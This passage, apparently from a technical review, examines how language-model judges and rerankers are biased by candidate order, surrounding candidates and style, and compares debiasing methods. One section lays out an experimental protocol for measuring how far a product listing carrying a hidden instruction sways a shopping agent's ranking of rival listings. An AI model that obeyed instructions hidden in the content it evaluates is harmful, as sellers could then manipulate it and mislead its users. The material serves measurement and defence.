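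The judge in this experiment saw the other texts only as background and did not score them, whereas a model ranking candidates must judge them all. The background texts also contained evidence about the question, which a careful judge might reasonably use. The experiment had no condition with neutral text of equal length, so part of the change may come from the longer prompt. The same design would work for rival candidates. A judge could rate listing A alone, then with B and C in view, and then with neutral text in place of B and C.

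### What comparisons alone can't separate

Suppose a judge usually prefers B, which has an elaborate description, to A, which has a plain one. B may be better, or the judge may simply like elaborate text. Many researchers try to separate the two with a formula like this one, where x is 1 for an elaborate text and 0 for a plain one:

log-odds of choosing the text shown first = (quality of first − quality of second) + c × (x of first − x of second) + κ

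The number c is the bonus for elaborate wording, and κ is the bonus for being shown first. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that comparisons can't determine c if each candidate has its own unknown quality and only one fixed text. Leaving κ aside, all of these explanations predict the same verdicts:

| Quality of A | Quality of B | Bonus for elaborate wording | Log-odds of B over A |
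|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

In general, one can add any amount c to the bonus and subtract it from the quality of every elaborate text without changing a single prediction. Collecting more data does not settle the value of c. In tests on 48 sets of real judgments, every value fitted equally well, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. If a program reports a single value, that value comes from its built-in assumptions, typically that quality and wording are unrelated.

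When that assumption is true, the correction can help. In a test with five cheaper judges, designed so that wording was unrelated to quality, it added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the five best answers that the ranking found. But on a collection of summaries in which longer texts tended to be better, the same kind of correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

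The order bonus κ does not have this problem, because swapping two texts changes their order without changing either text. Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to wording by presenting the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. This cancels out quality and isolates the effect of the wording, but only if the elaborate version adds nothing of value. When the same content is not available in two versions, a small set of comparisons whose answers are trusted can show whether a correction helps. With at least ten such comparisons, a test of this kind never enabled a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, but it failed to enable a helpful one in 41 to 66% of cases.

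The same problem arises when measuring whether a judge favours its own model family. If a Llama judge often prefers answers by Llama models, those answers may be better. Awuni and colleagues found that a common measure of this preference correlated at 0.95 with the estimated ability of the models that wrote the answers. They therefore compared different judges on answers from the same family. Each family's judges still favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

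Testing C's influence on A and B avoids most of this problem. The quality and wording of A and B are the same whether C is neutral or crafted, so subtracting one set of log-odds from the other cancels them out. The difference measures how far C moved the comparison, but it doesn't establish which verdict was right.

### Why averaging two orders can hide an effect

A common remedy for order effects is to ask in both orders and average the results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that this can make a judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. Take a judge that picks the first of two equally good texts 90% of the time, which corresponds to an order bonus of 2.20 nats. If A is better than B by 1 nat, the judge behaves as follows:

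| | Log-odds of A over B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 1 + 2.20 = 3.20 | 0.96 |
| A shown second | 1 − 2.20 = −1.20 | 0.23 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The average probability of 0.60 corresponds to log-odds of 0.39, but the true difference is 1. When candidates are nearly equal, the measured difference is about 1 − D² times the true one, where D is the probability of choosing the first text minus that of choosing the second when both are equally good. Here D is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so the measured difference between nearly equal candidates would be about 36% of the true one.

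The prediction also fitted real judges. The researchers estimated the order bonus on one set of questions and tested the formula on another. Across 15 judges, predicted and observed shrinkage correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. For Llama-4-Scout, the estimated sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the analysis included order. In a ranking of chatbots, ignoring order placed claude-v1 above GPT-4, while including it put GPT-4 first, in agreement with human votes.

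The same shrinkage could make C's influence look smaller than it is. If C moves the log-odds between A and B by 0.50 nats, averaging probabilities over both orders would give a shift of only about 0.18 for this judge. A model with a strong order effect could then seem less susceptible to C than a model without one. Calculating the log-odds separately for each order and then averaging them recovers the true value of 1 in the table, as long as the order bonus adds a constant amount. Rajput and colleagues averaged their results this way.

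### A protocol for the crafted candidate

These designs can be combined to test whether a crafted C changes how a model compares A and B. The two headphone listings stay the same throughout, and only the third entry varies:

| Condition | Third entry |
|---|---|
| Absent | none |
| Neutral | a listing for an unrelated product, such as a garden hose |
| Inferior | C's honest listing ($90, 20 hours) plus a harmless sentence |
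| Crafted | the same listing with a hidden instruction in place of that sentence |

All three versions of the third entry should have the same number of tokens, and the prompt should not state how many listings follow. The instruction should promote C without mentioning A or B, so that any change in how A and B compare is a side effect.

The steps are:

1. Choose many shopping requests, each with two nearly equal listings as A and B. Use separate calls for this selection. If the same calls also served as the baseline, pairs that looked equal by chance would drift apart in later calls, and the drift would look like an effect of C.
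2. Use all six orders when there are three listings and both orders when there are two. Give each condition the same number of calls, for example two for each of the six orders and six for each of the two.
3. Divide the calls of each condition into two equal runs, and send the calls for all conditions in random sequence.
4. Calculate the log-odds of A above B for each order, then average them within each run.
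5. Calculate the squared excess for each request and average it over all requests. For the margin of error, resample whole requests and not single calls.

The last point matters because calls about the same request tend to resemble one another. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, treating such judgments as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 83 to 84% of the time.

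Here are some invented results for one request, in nats:

| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Neutral | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Inferior | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Crafted | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Subtracting the conditions from one another in run 1 separates three possible influences:

| Comparison | What it measures | Shift | Squared excess | Corrected size |
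|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral − absent | having a third entry | 0.08 | −0.0004 | none detected |
| Inferior − neutral | C's honest content | 0.24 | 0.049 | 0.22 |
| Crafted − inferior | the hidden instruction | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.49 |

In this example, the instruction raises the probability that A ranks above B from about 60% to 72%, although it mentions neither. An experimenter who compared only the crafted and absent conditions would have measured a shift of 0.82 and attributed all of it to the attack.

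How well this works depends on the answer format. If the model returns rounded probabilities and the crafted C takes 98%, A and B may both show 1%, which makes them hard to compare. In that case, it is better to ask for a full ranking and count how often A comes above B. This count also includes any influence that C's name has on the order of A and B once the model has written it first in the ranking.

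Counting rankings also requires many more calls. If the model returns precise probabilities, the scheme above needs 48 calls per request, or 9,600 for 200 requests. With 50 rankings for each of the six orders in each run, and the same total number for the absent condition, it needs 2,400 calls per request, or 480,000 for all 200. Fewer calls per request may be enough to estimate the average shift across all requests.

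The six orders also let the experimenter measure the shift separately for each position of C. In a model with a causal mask, a shift that appears only when C comes before A or B would suggest that C changed how the model processed their text. In half of the requests, C should be inferior to B but not to A. If the shift from C's honest content is an attraction effect, it should reverse direction in those requests.

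Both the average signed shift and the corrected size are worth reporting. If a hidden instruction moved the odds by 0.5 nats towards A in half of the requests and towards B in the other half, the average signed shift would be zero and the corrected size would be 0.5 nats. An attacker could not use this effect to favour a particular rival, but the instruction would still have changed how the model compared the two honest listings in every request.

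## Is it better to judge each candidate alone?

If each candidate has its own prompt, A's score depends only on A's text and on chance. Adding, moving or rewriting C can't change that score, so isolation removes order effects, set effects and carry-over effects. A hidden instruction in C can still raise C's own score, but it can't change how A and B compare. The program can also store the scores and compare them with scores from another list.

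Pairwise judging gives only part of this protection. C can't affect the verdict between A and B, but it can still affect how they rank, because the program combines the verdicts from all the pairs. Suppose the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A ranks first without C, but adding C gives each listing one win, so A and B tie even though the verdict between them hasn't changed. Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent preferences of this kind in 10.8% of samples with Llama-3-8B and 7.6% with Llama-3-70B.

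A model that judges each candidate alone can't use the others as context, a drawback *Re³Rank* (2026) notes in a comparison of reranking methods. How much this matters depends on the task.

### One yes/no question per option

In the Jev study, Rajput and colleagues tested isolation directly by asking the model a separate yes/no question about each label, rather than having it choose one from a list. They then took the label with the highest probability of "yes". This nearly eliminated set effects. With up to 128 options, the ratio between the scores of A and B typically shifted by less than 0.02 nats, compared with 0.20 to 0.52 nats when a single label was added to an ordinary list. The questions shared a call, but the scores were the same to within the noise when each question had its own call.

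However, accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower with separate yes/no questions than with a choice from the same options (95% interval 7.0 to 10.5). At 128 options, it was 69.3% with separate questions and 84.9% with a choice. A likely reason is that several labels can fit the same message, and a yes/no question about one label doesn't test whether another fits better. Ties were not the cause, since the top score was tied in only 3.9% of calls.

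Kev-4B, the model that scores each option independently, also lost accuracy as the list grew. The table shows percentage accuracy on 283 closely contested texts.

| Model | 2 options | 255 options, extras unrelated to the task | 255 options, extras from the same dataset first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, options scored separately | 74.7 | 57.8 | 59.2 |
| Jev, choice from the list | 72.9 | 62.7 | 67.8 |
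| Small Qwen model, all options in the prompt | 54.9 | 49.7 | 51.0 |

With independent scores, the correct label must outscore every other label, so adding wrong labels can lower accuracy but never raise it. A model that sees the whole list could use the extra labels to choose better, although none of the three did here. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test the effect of judging each label alone. The researchers selected these texts because Jev was unsure about them, which puts Jev at a disadvantage.

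### The opposite result in search

Ebrahimi and colleagues reranked search results with the same version of Jev and got better rankings when they asked about each passage separately. They compared this with asking Jev to choose the most relevant of 100 passages and ranking all 100 by the resulting probabilities. The separate questions asked for either a yes/no answer or a grade from 0 to 3, and both kinds beat the single choice on 13 of 14 datasets.

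On most datasets, the researchers had to shorten the passages to fit all 100 into one request. The table shows nDCG@10 for the four datasets where the full passages fit. In the tournament, Jev chose from smaller groups and then from the winners of those groups.

| Dataset | Choice from 100 | Tournament | Yes/no questions | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search 2019 | 0.551 | 0.623 | 0.667 | 0.707 |
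| Web search 2020 | 0.548 | 0.615 | 0.672 | 0.686 |
| Difficult web searches | 0.314 | 0.355 | 0.350 | 0.371 |
| DBpedia | 0.358 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.432 |

The difference between the tasks probably explains the reversal. A bank message has one correct label, but a search can have many relevant passages, and nDCG@10 depends on the order of the top ten. A question about the single best passage gives little information about the other nine. Jev's probabilities also come in steps of 0.01 and must add up to 1, so if a few passages take most of the probability, many others will tie at zero. The program left tied passages in BM25's order.

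The result shows that asking separate questions can produce a better ranking than asking for one choice from a long list, although 20 passages still shared each request. Grading cost $2.10 per 1,000 searches, compared with $0.82 for a choice from shortened passages.

### Ties between good answers

Another common task is to generate several answers to a prompt and keep the best one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much of the possible gain a judge achieves:

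recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Picking one at random gives an average quality of 0.74. Recovery is 100% for a judge that always picks the best answer and 0% for one that gives all four the same score, because it has to pick at random.

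The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and four answers to each prompt. GPT-5 scored each answer on its own, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its recovery, measured against quality scores supplied with the data, was only 21.0%, partly because of ties. GPT-5 used about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time.

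The usual check would not have revealed this problem, because the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the quality scores was a respectable 0.47. Much of that came from differences between prompts, as in this invented example:

| | Quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer 1 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Easy prompt, answer 2 | 0.8 | 90 |
| Hard prompt, answer 1 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Hard prompt, answer 2 | 0.3 | 40 |

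The correlation across all four answers is 0.98, but the judge can't identify the better answer to either prompt. The within-prompt correlation, calculated after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and qualities, measures how useful the scores are for choosing between answers to the same prompt. It was 0.27 for GPT-5.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly, on 7,000 pairs for which separate scores were also available.

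| | Ties | Correct verdicts, counting a tie as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were tied although one answer was better. Comparison broke nearly all of these ties, with an accuracy of 78.5%. GPT-5 could therefore often see a difference that its separate scores did not express. (The sample included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which inflate the recovery figures.)

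Comparing answers did worse than scoring them separately in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, where the judge compared all six pairs. Recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. The result is uncertain because the samples contained only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's 79.8% is far above its 21.0% on the full set. Still, the gain from 21% to 61% applies to choosing between two answers and may not carry over to longer lists.

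Comparing candidates may also be less necessary with a better judge. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain using only separate scores.

Breaking a tie is useful only if the verdict reflects a real difference. When Landesberg averaged five separate scores per answer, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each. The average scores for the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with one judge and 0.36 with the other, yet the judges still picked winners. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair disagreed with the majority.

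That figure includes order effects as well as chance, because the order of the answers varied between calls. The answers also averaged more than 9 out of 10, so their scores could show little difference between them. On average, it took 11 comparisons for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50.

### When comparison magnifies tone

Tripathi and colleagues found that comparison can also magnify irrelevant differences. In one test, they used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check. Both answers to each prompt obeyed all the rules, but one was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge was supposed to consider only the rules, so the correct verdict was a tie.

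In another test, the researchers took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. A different model then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, with instructions to keep the facts the same. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a reversal. For comparisons, they combined the results from both orders. All figures are percentages.

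| Judge | Correct ties, separate scores | Correct ties, comparison | Reversals, separate scores | Reversals, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6 | 2.4 | 9.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.2 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.5 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.0 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 32.3 |

Averaged over judges and styles, preferences reversed in about 35% of comparisons and 9% of cases with separate scores. Some reversals may be reasonable, because a more confident or detailed answer to an open question can be better. The test with formatting rules doesn't have this weakness. When the researchers made rule-breaking answers more assertive in that test, comparison became much less accurate if the answer broke only one or two of its three rules, while separate scores stayed reliable.

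### Why both results can hold

Both Landesberg and Tripathi et al. observed almost the same behaviour. Judges seldom declared a tie when they compared two answers, but often gave equal scores when they saw the answers separately. Most of Landesberg's pairs differed in quality, so a tie usually missed a real difference. In the test with formatting rules, the answers were equally good by design, so picking a winner was always a mistake.

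Suppose product listings A and B deserve 4.3 and 4.1 points out of 5, but a judge that sees them separately gives both a 4. A direct comparison may reveal the difference. This helps the shopper if the difference comes from battery life, but not if it comes from a more confident sales pitch. Scoring listings separately hides small differences of both kinds.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports both patterns with the same judges. It uses 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench, and 319 pairs from LLMBar in which the worse answer looked good but did not follow the instruction. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people, in percent.

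| Judge | Ordinary answers, separate scores | Ordinary answers, comparison | Deceptive answers, separate scores | Deceptive answers, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Part of the reversal may come from the scoring method. For the deceptive answers, the researchers calculated each separate score as an average weighted by the model's probabilities, which avoids most ties. For the ordinary answers, they used the grade the model wrote, so ties were more likely to hurt separate scoring.

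The judges sometimes chose a deceptive answer even after identifying its flaw. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that led to a wrong verdict in a comparison, and 64 of them correctly described the winning answer's flaw. The researchers therefore had the model analyse each answer in a separate call before comparing the two. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised accuracy on deceptive answers from 68.0% to 78.1% but lowered it on ordinary ones from 67.2% to 64.1%.

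### Duplicates and other properties of a set

A score for A alone can't reflect whether A repeats B, contradicts it or supplies a missing fact. But a program can measure repetition without putting the candidates into a shared prompt. A method called maximal marginal relevance picks documents one at a time, using relevance scores that it already has. With a common setting, it picks the document with the highest value of

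0.7 × relevance − 0.3 × similarity to the closest document already picked

Suppose A and an exact copy of A both have a relevance of 0.82, while B has a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity to A of 0.30. After picking A, the program scores the copy at 0.7 × 0.82 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.27 and B at 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.47, so B comes second. A known formula ranks the copy below B, and the copy's text is never in the prompt where the model judges B.

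Language models don't reliably avoid repetition when they see all the candidates. In the study with fixed pools of eight news articles, Arat and Sefer asked three models to rank only by relevance, then measured how many words the top articles shared. GPT-5-mini's top three and top five were more repetitive than those from BM25 or maximal marginal relevance. Llama 3.1 8B's top five were less repetitive than BM25's, and Qwen2.5 7B fell between the other two models.

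Arat and Sefer interpret Llama's result as implicit diversification, but Llama's top articles still had more in common than randomly chosen ones. Llama's ranking was also the least similar to BM25's. A less accurate ranking is closer to random, so it tends to contain less repetition even if the model doesn't account for duplicates.

The goal given to the model seems to matter more than whether it sees the documents together. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 rerankers in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval*, using 2,061 questions that require facts from several documents. A language model rated each selected set out of 100 on nine criteria, including how well it avoided repetition. On that criterion, MonoT5, which scores documents separately, received 68.7, and RankZephyr, which orders them together, received 68.4. Rank4Gen, which selects a set, received 80.4, but it picked about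 three documents instead of five, and a smaller set leaves less room for repetition.

The two methods that select sets also had the highest overall scores on these questions (45.9 and 43.9, compared with 41.0 for the next best method). On 200 longer research questions, they scored 36.2 and 36.5, barely above the 36.1 that search results scored without reranking.

### Conditions that favour each approach

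| Condition | Better starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores must be comparable between lists, or meet a fixed standard | separate scores | the rest of the list can't shift them |
| Authors may manipulate their text or style | separate scores | C can't affect A and B, and tone has less influence |
| Many candidates may be good, and each needs a grade | separate scores | a single choice says little about the rest |
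| Exactly one of several overlapping options is correct | choice from the full list | the model can see which option fits best |
| Two ordinary candidates are close, and separate scores often tie | pairwise comparison | it can reveal real differences in quality |
| The selected candidates must complement one another | separate scores, then selection as a set | relevance alone ignores repetition and gaps |

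These conditions can conflict. A shopping agent may have to choose between nearly equal products whose sellers all have a reason to manipulate it. It could score each listing separately, compare only the closest ones in pairs, and remove duplicates with a formula. C's text would then never appear in the prompt that compares A with B, although C could still take a place among the finalists. None of these studies tested that combination, and tone could still influence the pairwise comparisons.

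## How can the influence be reduced when candidates are judged together?

Most remedies target the order of the candidates. A program can call the model several times with different orders and combine the answers. It can also use a model trained on many orders, or one rebuilt so that order makes no difference. But even completely removing order effects does not remove set effects.

Removing order effects doesn't necessarily stop candidates from influencing one another. The simple rule from the discussion of decoys gives a product one win for each rival it beats on each attribute. Listing A, B and C in a different order doesn't change the result, but A and B tie without C, and A leads when C is added. In general, an order-invariant score for A has the form f(A, {B, C}), where the braces mean that the order of B and C doesn't matter. The score can still depend on C, so C can affect how A compares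 with B.

### Three procedures without training

Bito and colleagues compared three procedures on lists of 25 films or books.

**Averaging over shuffled orders** works like this:

1. Shuffle the candidates and have the model rank them. Do this three times.
2. In each ranking, give a candidate one point for every candidate below it.
3. Add up the points and sort.

If the three rankings are A-B-C, B-A-C and A-C-B, the totals are 5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. *Found in the Middle* (2023) proposed a version that instead finds the ranking closest to all the others. The paper reported gains of up to 18% for GPT-3.5 and 52% for Mistral on sorting and passage ranking.

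**Repeated selection** builds the ranking from the top:

1. Shuffle the candidates and have the model rank them.
2. Move the top candidate to the final ranking and delete it from the list.
3. Shuffle the rest and repeat until the list is empty.

**Calibration for position** first measures the model's bias and then corrects for it. The version that Bito and colleagues tested adapts a method called STELLA:

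1. Take up to 150 lists with a known relevant candidate. Put that candidate in every position, five times each, and record which position the model picks.
2. For a new list, keep a probability for each candidate that it is the relevant one.
3. Have the model rank the list, and use the position of its top choice to update all the probabilities.
4. Shuffle and repeat, up to ten times, then sort by the most decisive set of probabilities.

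For example, suppose the model picks position 3 in 60% of cases when the relevant candidate is there, and in 20% of cases when the relevant candidate is in position 1. A pick of position 3 then triples the odds that the relevant candidate is the third rather than the first.

The table gives the range over three models. The hit rate is the share of lists with a relevant item in the top five.

| Procedure | Calls per list | Average tau | Hit rate, films | Hit rate, books |
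|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.58–0.70 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.21–0.25 |
| Averaging | 3 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Repeated selection | 25 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.21–0.25 |
| Calibration | up to 10, after a one-off stage | 0.06–0.12 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.23–0.26 |

Repeated selection gave the most consistent rankings, but it needs one call per candidate, and the calls must run in sequence because each depends on the previous winner. Even at a tau of 0.83, two runs disagree on about 25 of the 300 pairs. The extra calls hardly changed the hit rate, so they did not make the rankings more accurate.

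Calibration, mentioned earlier, had the best hit rate but very unstable rankings. A likely reason is that each update uses only the model's top choice. A candidate that never wins still gains or loses probability according to its position in the list, so the lower part of the ranking depends on the shuffles. This may not matter to a user who wants one good film, but it matters a great deal to a seller whose product ranks eighth in one run and twentieth in the next. The one-off stage also takes many calls, up to 150 × 25 × 5 = 18,750 for lists of 25.

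A calibration method from *Learning from Emptiness* needs less computation and estimates the bias from placeholder texts. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that graded search passages from 0 to 3, 20 per prompt. Across 18 collections it made almost no difference. Two shuffles of the same 100 passages disagreed on 29.8% of pairs without it and 29.3% with it. The method may do better in its original setting, where the model writes out a ranking instead of giving grades.

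Averaging ten orders helped more. It raised nDCG@10 from 0.370 to 0.465, a large gain in quality, but took ten times the computation. The rankings still depended noticeably on which ten orders the program drew, with 18.0% disagreement between one average of ten and another.

None of these methods removes a set effect when all the candidates share every prompt. If C shifts the log-odds between A and B by 0.4 nats in each order, averaging over the orders still leaves a shift of 0.4 nats. Repeated selection changes which candidates appear together from round to round, but only by removing the winners.

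### Random batches and contextual relevance

A program can also vary which candidates share a prompt. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* uses a question about the role of sea otters in kelp forests to show why this might help. One passage explains that otters control sea urchins. Another explains that unchecked urchins destroy kelp, but doesn't mention otters. The second passage is clearly relevant when read with the first, but a model may reject it if the only other passage in the prompt is about whales.

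The paper therefore defines a document's contextual relevance as an average over the batches in which it could appear:

contextual relevance of A = average of P(the model judges A relevant in batch S), over all batches S that contain A

The average covers both the other documents in the batch and their order. In this invented example, the model judges four headphone listings, A to D, in batches of two. Each figure is the probability that the model judges the listing relevant, averaged over both orders.

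| | A and B together | With C | With D | Contextual relevance | The same without C in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Averaging over batches makes the ranking depend less on the chance makeup of any single batch, but the average still depends on which candidates are in the pool. Suppose candidate A ranks above candidate B only because A looks especially good beside candidate C. If C leaves the pool, B ranks above A, although neither A nor B has changed.

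Averaging over random batches dilutes C's influence when the pool is large. With batches of 10 drawn from 100 documents, C appears in only 9 of every 99 batches that contain A, or about 9%. If C's presence lowered A's probability by 0.60, A's contextual relevance would fall by only about 0.05.

Trying every batch is impossible, so the paper samples them. It starts with random batches and counts how often the model judges each document relevant. Then it becomes adaptive:

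1. For each document, draw a random value from the range that its counts make plausible.
2. Put the ten documents with the highest values in the next batch.
3. Ask the model which are relevant, and update the counts.

Documents with good records appear often, as do some with short records, whose plausible range is wide. The table shows nDCG@10 on BRIGHT's reasoning tasks and on BEIR, a mixed collection of search tasks.

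| Method | Calls | BRIGHT | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.357 |
| Heapsort on sets of three | about 110 | 0.256 | 0.408 |
| Random batches | 100 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| 75 random batches, then 25 adaptive | 100 | 0.294 | 0.429 |

Most of the gain came from the random batches. Adaptive sampling helped more when fewer calls were allowed. After 50 calls on BEIR, the versions that switched to it early scored 0.417, compared with 0.393 for random batches alone. But its calls have to run in sequence, and it may undo some of the dilution, because if A and C are both strong, they will appear together in far more than 9% of A's batches.

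Part of the improvement probably has nothing to do with context. The researchers had the model judge one relevant document per query 30 times, in batches of ten. About 55% of the variation in its verdicts also occurred with identical prompts, 36% came from changing the order, and 9% came from changing the other documents. Repeating the same prompt would average out the largest share. The paper treats these percentages as a rough guide because the sources of variation are not fully independent.

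### Training on many orders

Training is a one-time expense, unlike repeated calls, which cost money at every search. Qiao and colleagues combined two training remedies in a model called DebiasFirst. One is the rotated training lists mentioned earlier, which they make by shuffling the passages, dividing them into groups and rotating the groups. With 20 passages in four groups, a passage in place 3 also appears in places 18, 13 and 8.

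The other remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight in training to movements that a biased model rarely makes. To find out which these are, Qiao and colleagues had an existing reranker order 30,000 shuffled lists of 20 passages and calculated

ω(i, r) = (number of passages that moved from input place i to output place r) / (number of all passages observed)

Without an order effect, each of the 400 combinations of i and r would have a share of 1/400, or 0.25%. When passage x should rank above passage y, the training penalty for the pair is

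ln(1 + exp(score of y − score of x)) / ((rank of x + rank of y) × ω_x × ω_y)

The numerator is large when the model scores y above x. The ranks are the correct ones, so mistakes near the top count more. Suppose that in 0.5% of observations the best passage comes first in the prompt and the model ranks it first, but in only 0.125% it comes last in the prompt and the model ranks it first. A mistake about that passage then counts four times as much when it comes last in the prompt as when it comes first.

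Across ten collections, DebiasFirst had an average nDCG@10 (out of 100) of 52.4 with passages in the retriever's order and 52.0 with passages shuffled. Rotation alone scored 51.9 in both cases, and weighting alone scored 52.5 and 51.9, so either remedy worked about as well as the two combined. When Frohmann and colleagues adapted DebiasFirst to their grading task, adding weighting to shuffled training again gave no measurable improvement.

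DebiasFirst performs more evenly across positions, but it does worse than some other models when the relevant passage comes early. It did worse than RankZephyr when that passage was in the first three places, and worse than First and ListT5 when it was in the first four. A retriever often puts the relevant passage there, and on ordinary MS MARCO searches DebiasFirst scored 43.7 against 44.3 for First. Its higher average comes from other collections. Qiao and colleagues tested only windows of 20 passages.

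Training also compared well with averaging. DebiasFirst's single rankings beat First's averaged rankings in all 20 comparisons on one set of web searches and in 17 of 20 on another. Averaging still improved DebiasFirst, but by less than it improved First.

Frohmann and colleagues penalize the disagreement itself. During training, the model grades the same passages in two orders, and the penalty for each passage is

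(grade in order 1 − target)² + 5 × (average squared distance of the two grades from their mean)

If the target is 2.3 and the model gives 2.4 in one order and 2.0 in the other, the mean is 2.2 and the penalty is 0.01 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.21. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the inconsistency between orders. The target is still necessary because a model could be perfectly consistent by giving every passage the same grade.

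The last column of the table is for a program that accepts every passage above a fixed score. Of the passages the program accepted in at least one of two shuffles, the column shows the share it accepted in both.

| Training | nDCG@10 | Pairs on which two shuffles disagree | Overlap of accepted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 0.449 | 20.9% | 0.66 |
| Shuffled orders | 0.455 | 12.9% | 0.76 |
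| DebiasFirst, adapted | 0.454 | 12.8% | 0.76 |
| Penalty for disagreement | 0.459 | 8.3% | 0.84 |

The four models rank almost equally well but differ widely in consistency. The last model was more consistent with one call than the untrained model was with ten.

The same researchers tested whether consistency across orders carries over to changes in the set. They deleted one random passage from each list of 100, added the retriever's next passage at the end, and compared the rankings of the 99 passages in both lists. The top ten changed for 75% of queries with the untrained model, 65% after training on one order, and 36% after training with the penalty. Training for order therefore reduced the sensitivity to the set by about half, but left a good deal of it. (Passages below the gap also moved up one place, and some moved to a different prompt, so not all of these changes are pure set effects.)

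### Changing the architecture

Training can only discourage a model from using the order of the candidates, but changing how attention works can make parts of the prompt unavailable to it. Three such designs differ in how much information from the other candidates can affect candidate A's score.

*Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes SCaLR, which encodes the candidates separately. Each candidate's tokens can use the request but not the other candidates, and all candidates have the same position numbers. The prompt ends with an identifier for each candidate. Each identifier can use every candidate's text but not the other identifiers, and A's final score comes from A's identifier. SCaLR also calculates a second score for A from the end of A's own text. This score can't depend on B or C, and SCaLR uses it in training to keep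 the final scores comparable between lists.

Reversing or shuffling the passages lowered SCaLR's nDCG@10 by at most 1 point on four collections, so order had little effect on ranking quality. Ren and colleagues don't report how often equally relevant passages swapped places, though. The choice of other passages in the prompt could still affect the ranking, because passage A's identifier can use passage C's text.

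The model in *Set-Encoder* (Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) narrows this connection. It processes each passage in a separate sequence, and every sequence starts from the same position number. Each sequence contains one summary token, which is the only token in it that other passages' tokens can use. The ranking is the same for every input order, but C can still affect A and B through its summary token.

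InvariRank, the model in *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026), puts all the candidates in one prompt but lets each candidate's tokens use only the instructions, the user's history and that candidate's own text. Every candidate also has the same position numbers. The score of A therefore has the form g(history, A) and doesn't depend on B or C, which removes both set effects and order effects. The candidates affect one another only in training, where the penalty depends on how their scores compare.

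The table compares InvariRank with the same models after ordinary training on the same task, for lists of 25.

| Model and dataset | Tau, ordinary | Tau, InvariRank | nDCG@10, ordinary | nDCG@10, InvariRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, films | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.849 | 0.817 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, books | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.411 | 0.387 |
| Mistral-7B, films | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| Mistral-7B, books | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.462 | 0.417 |

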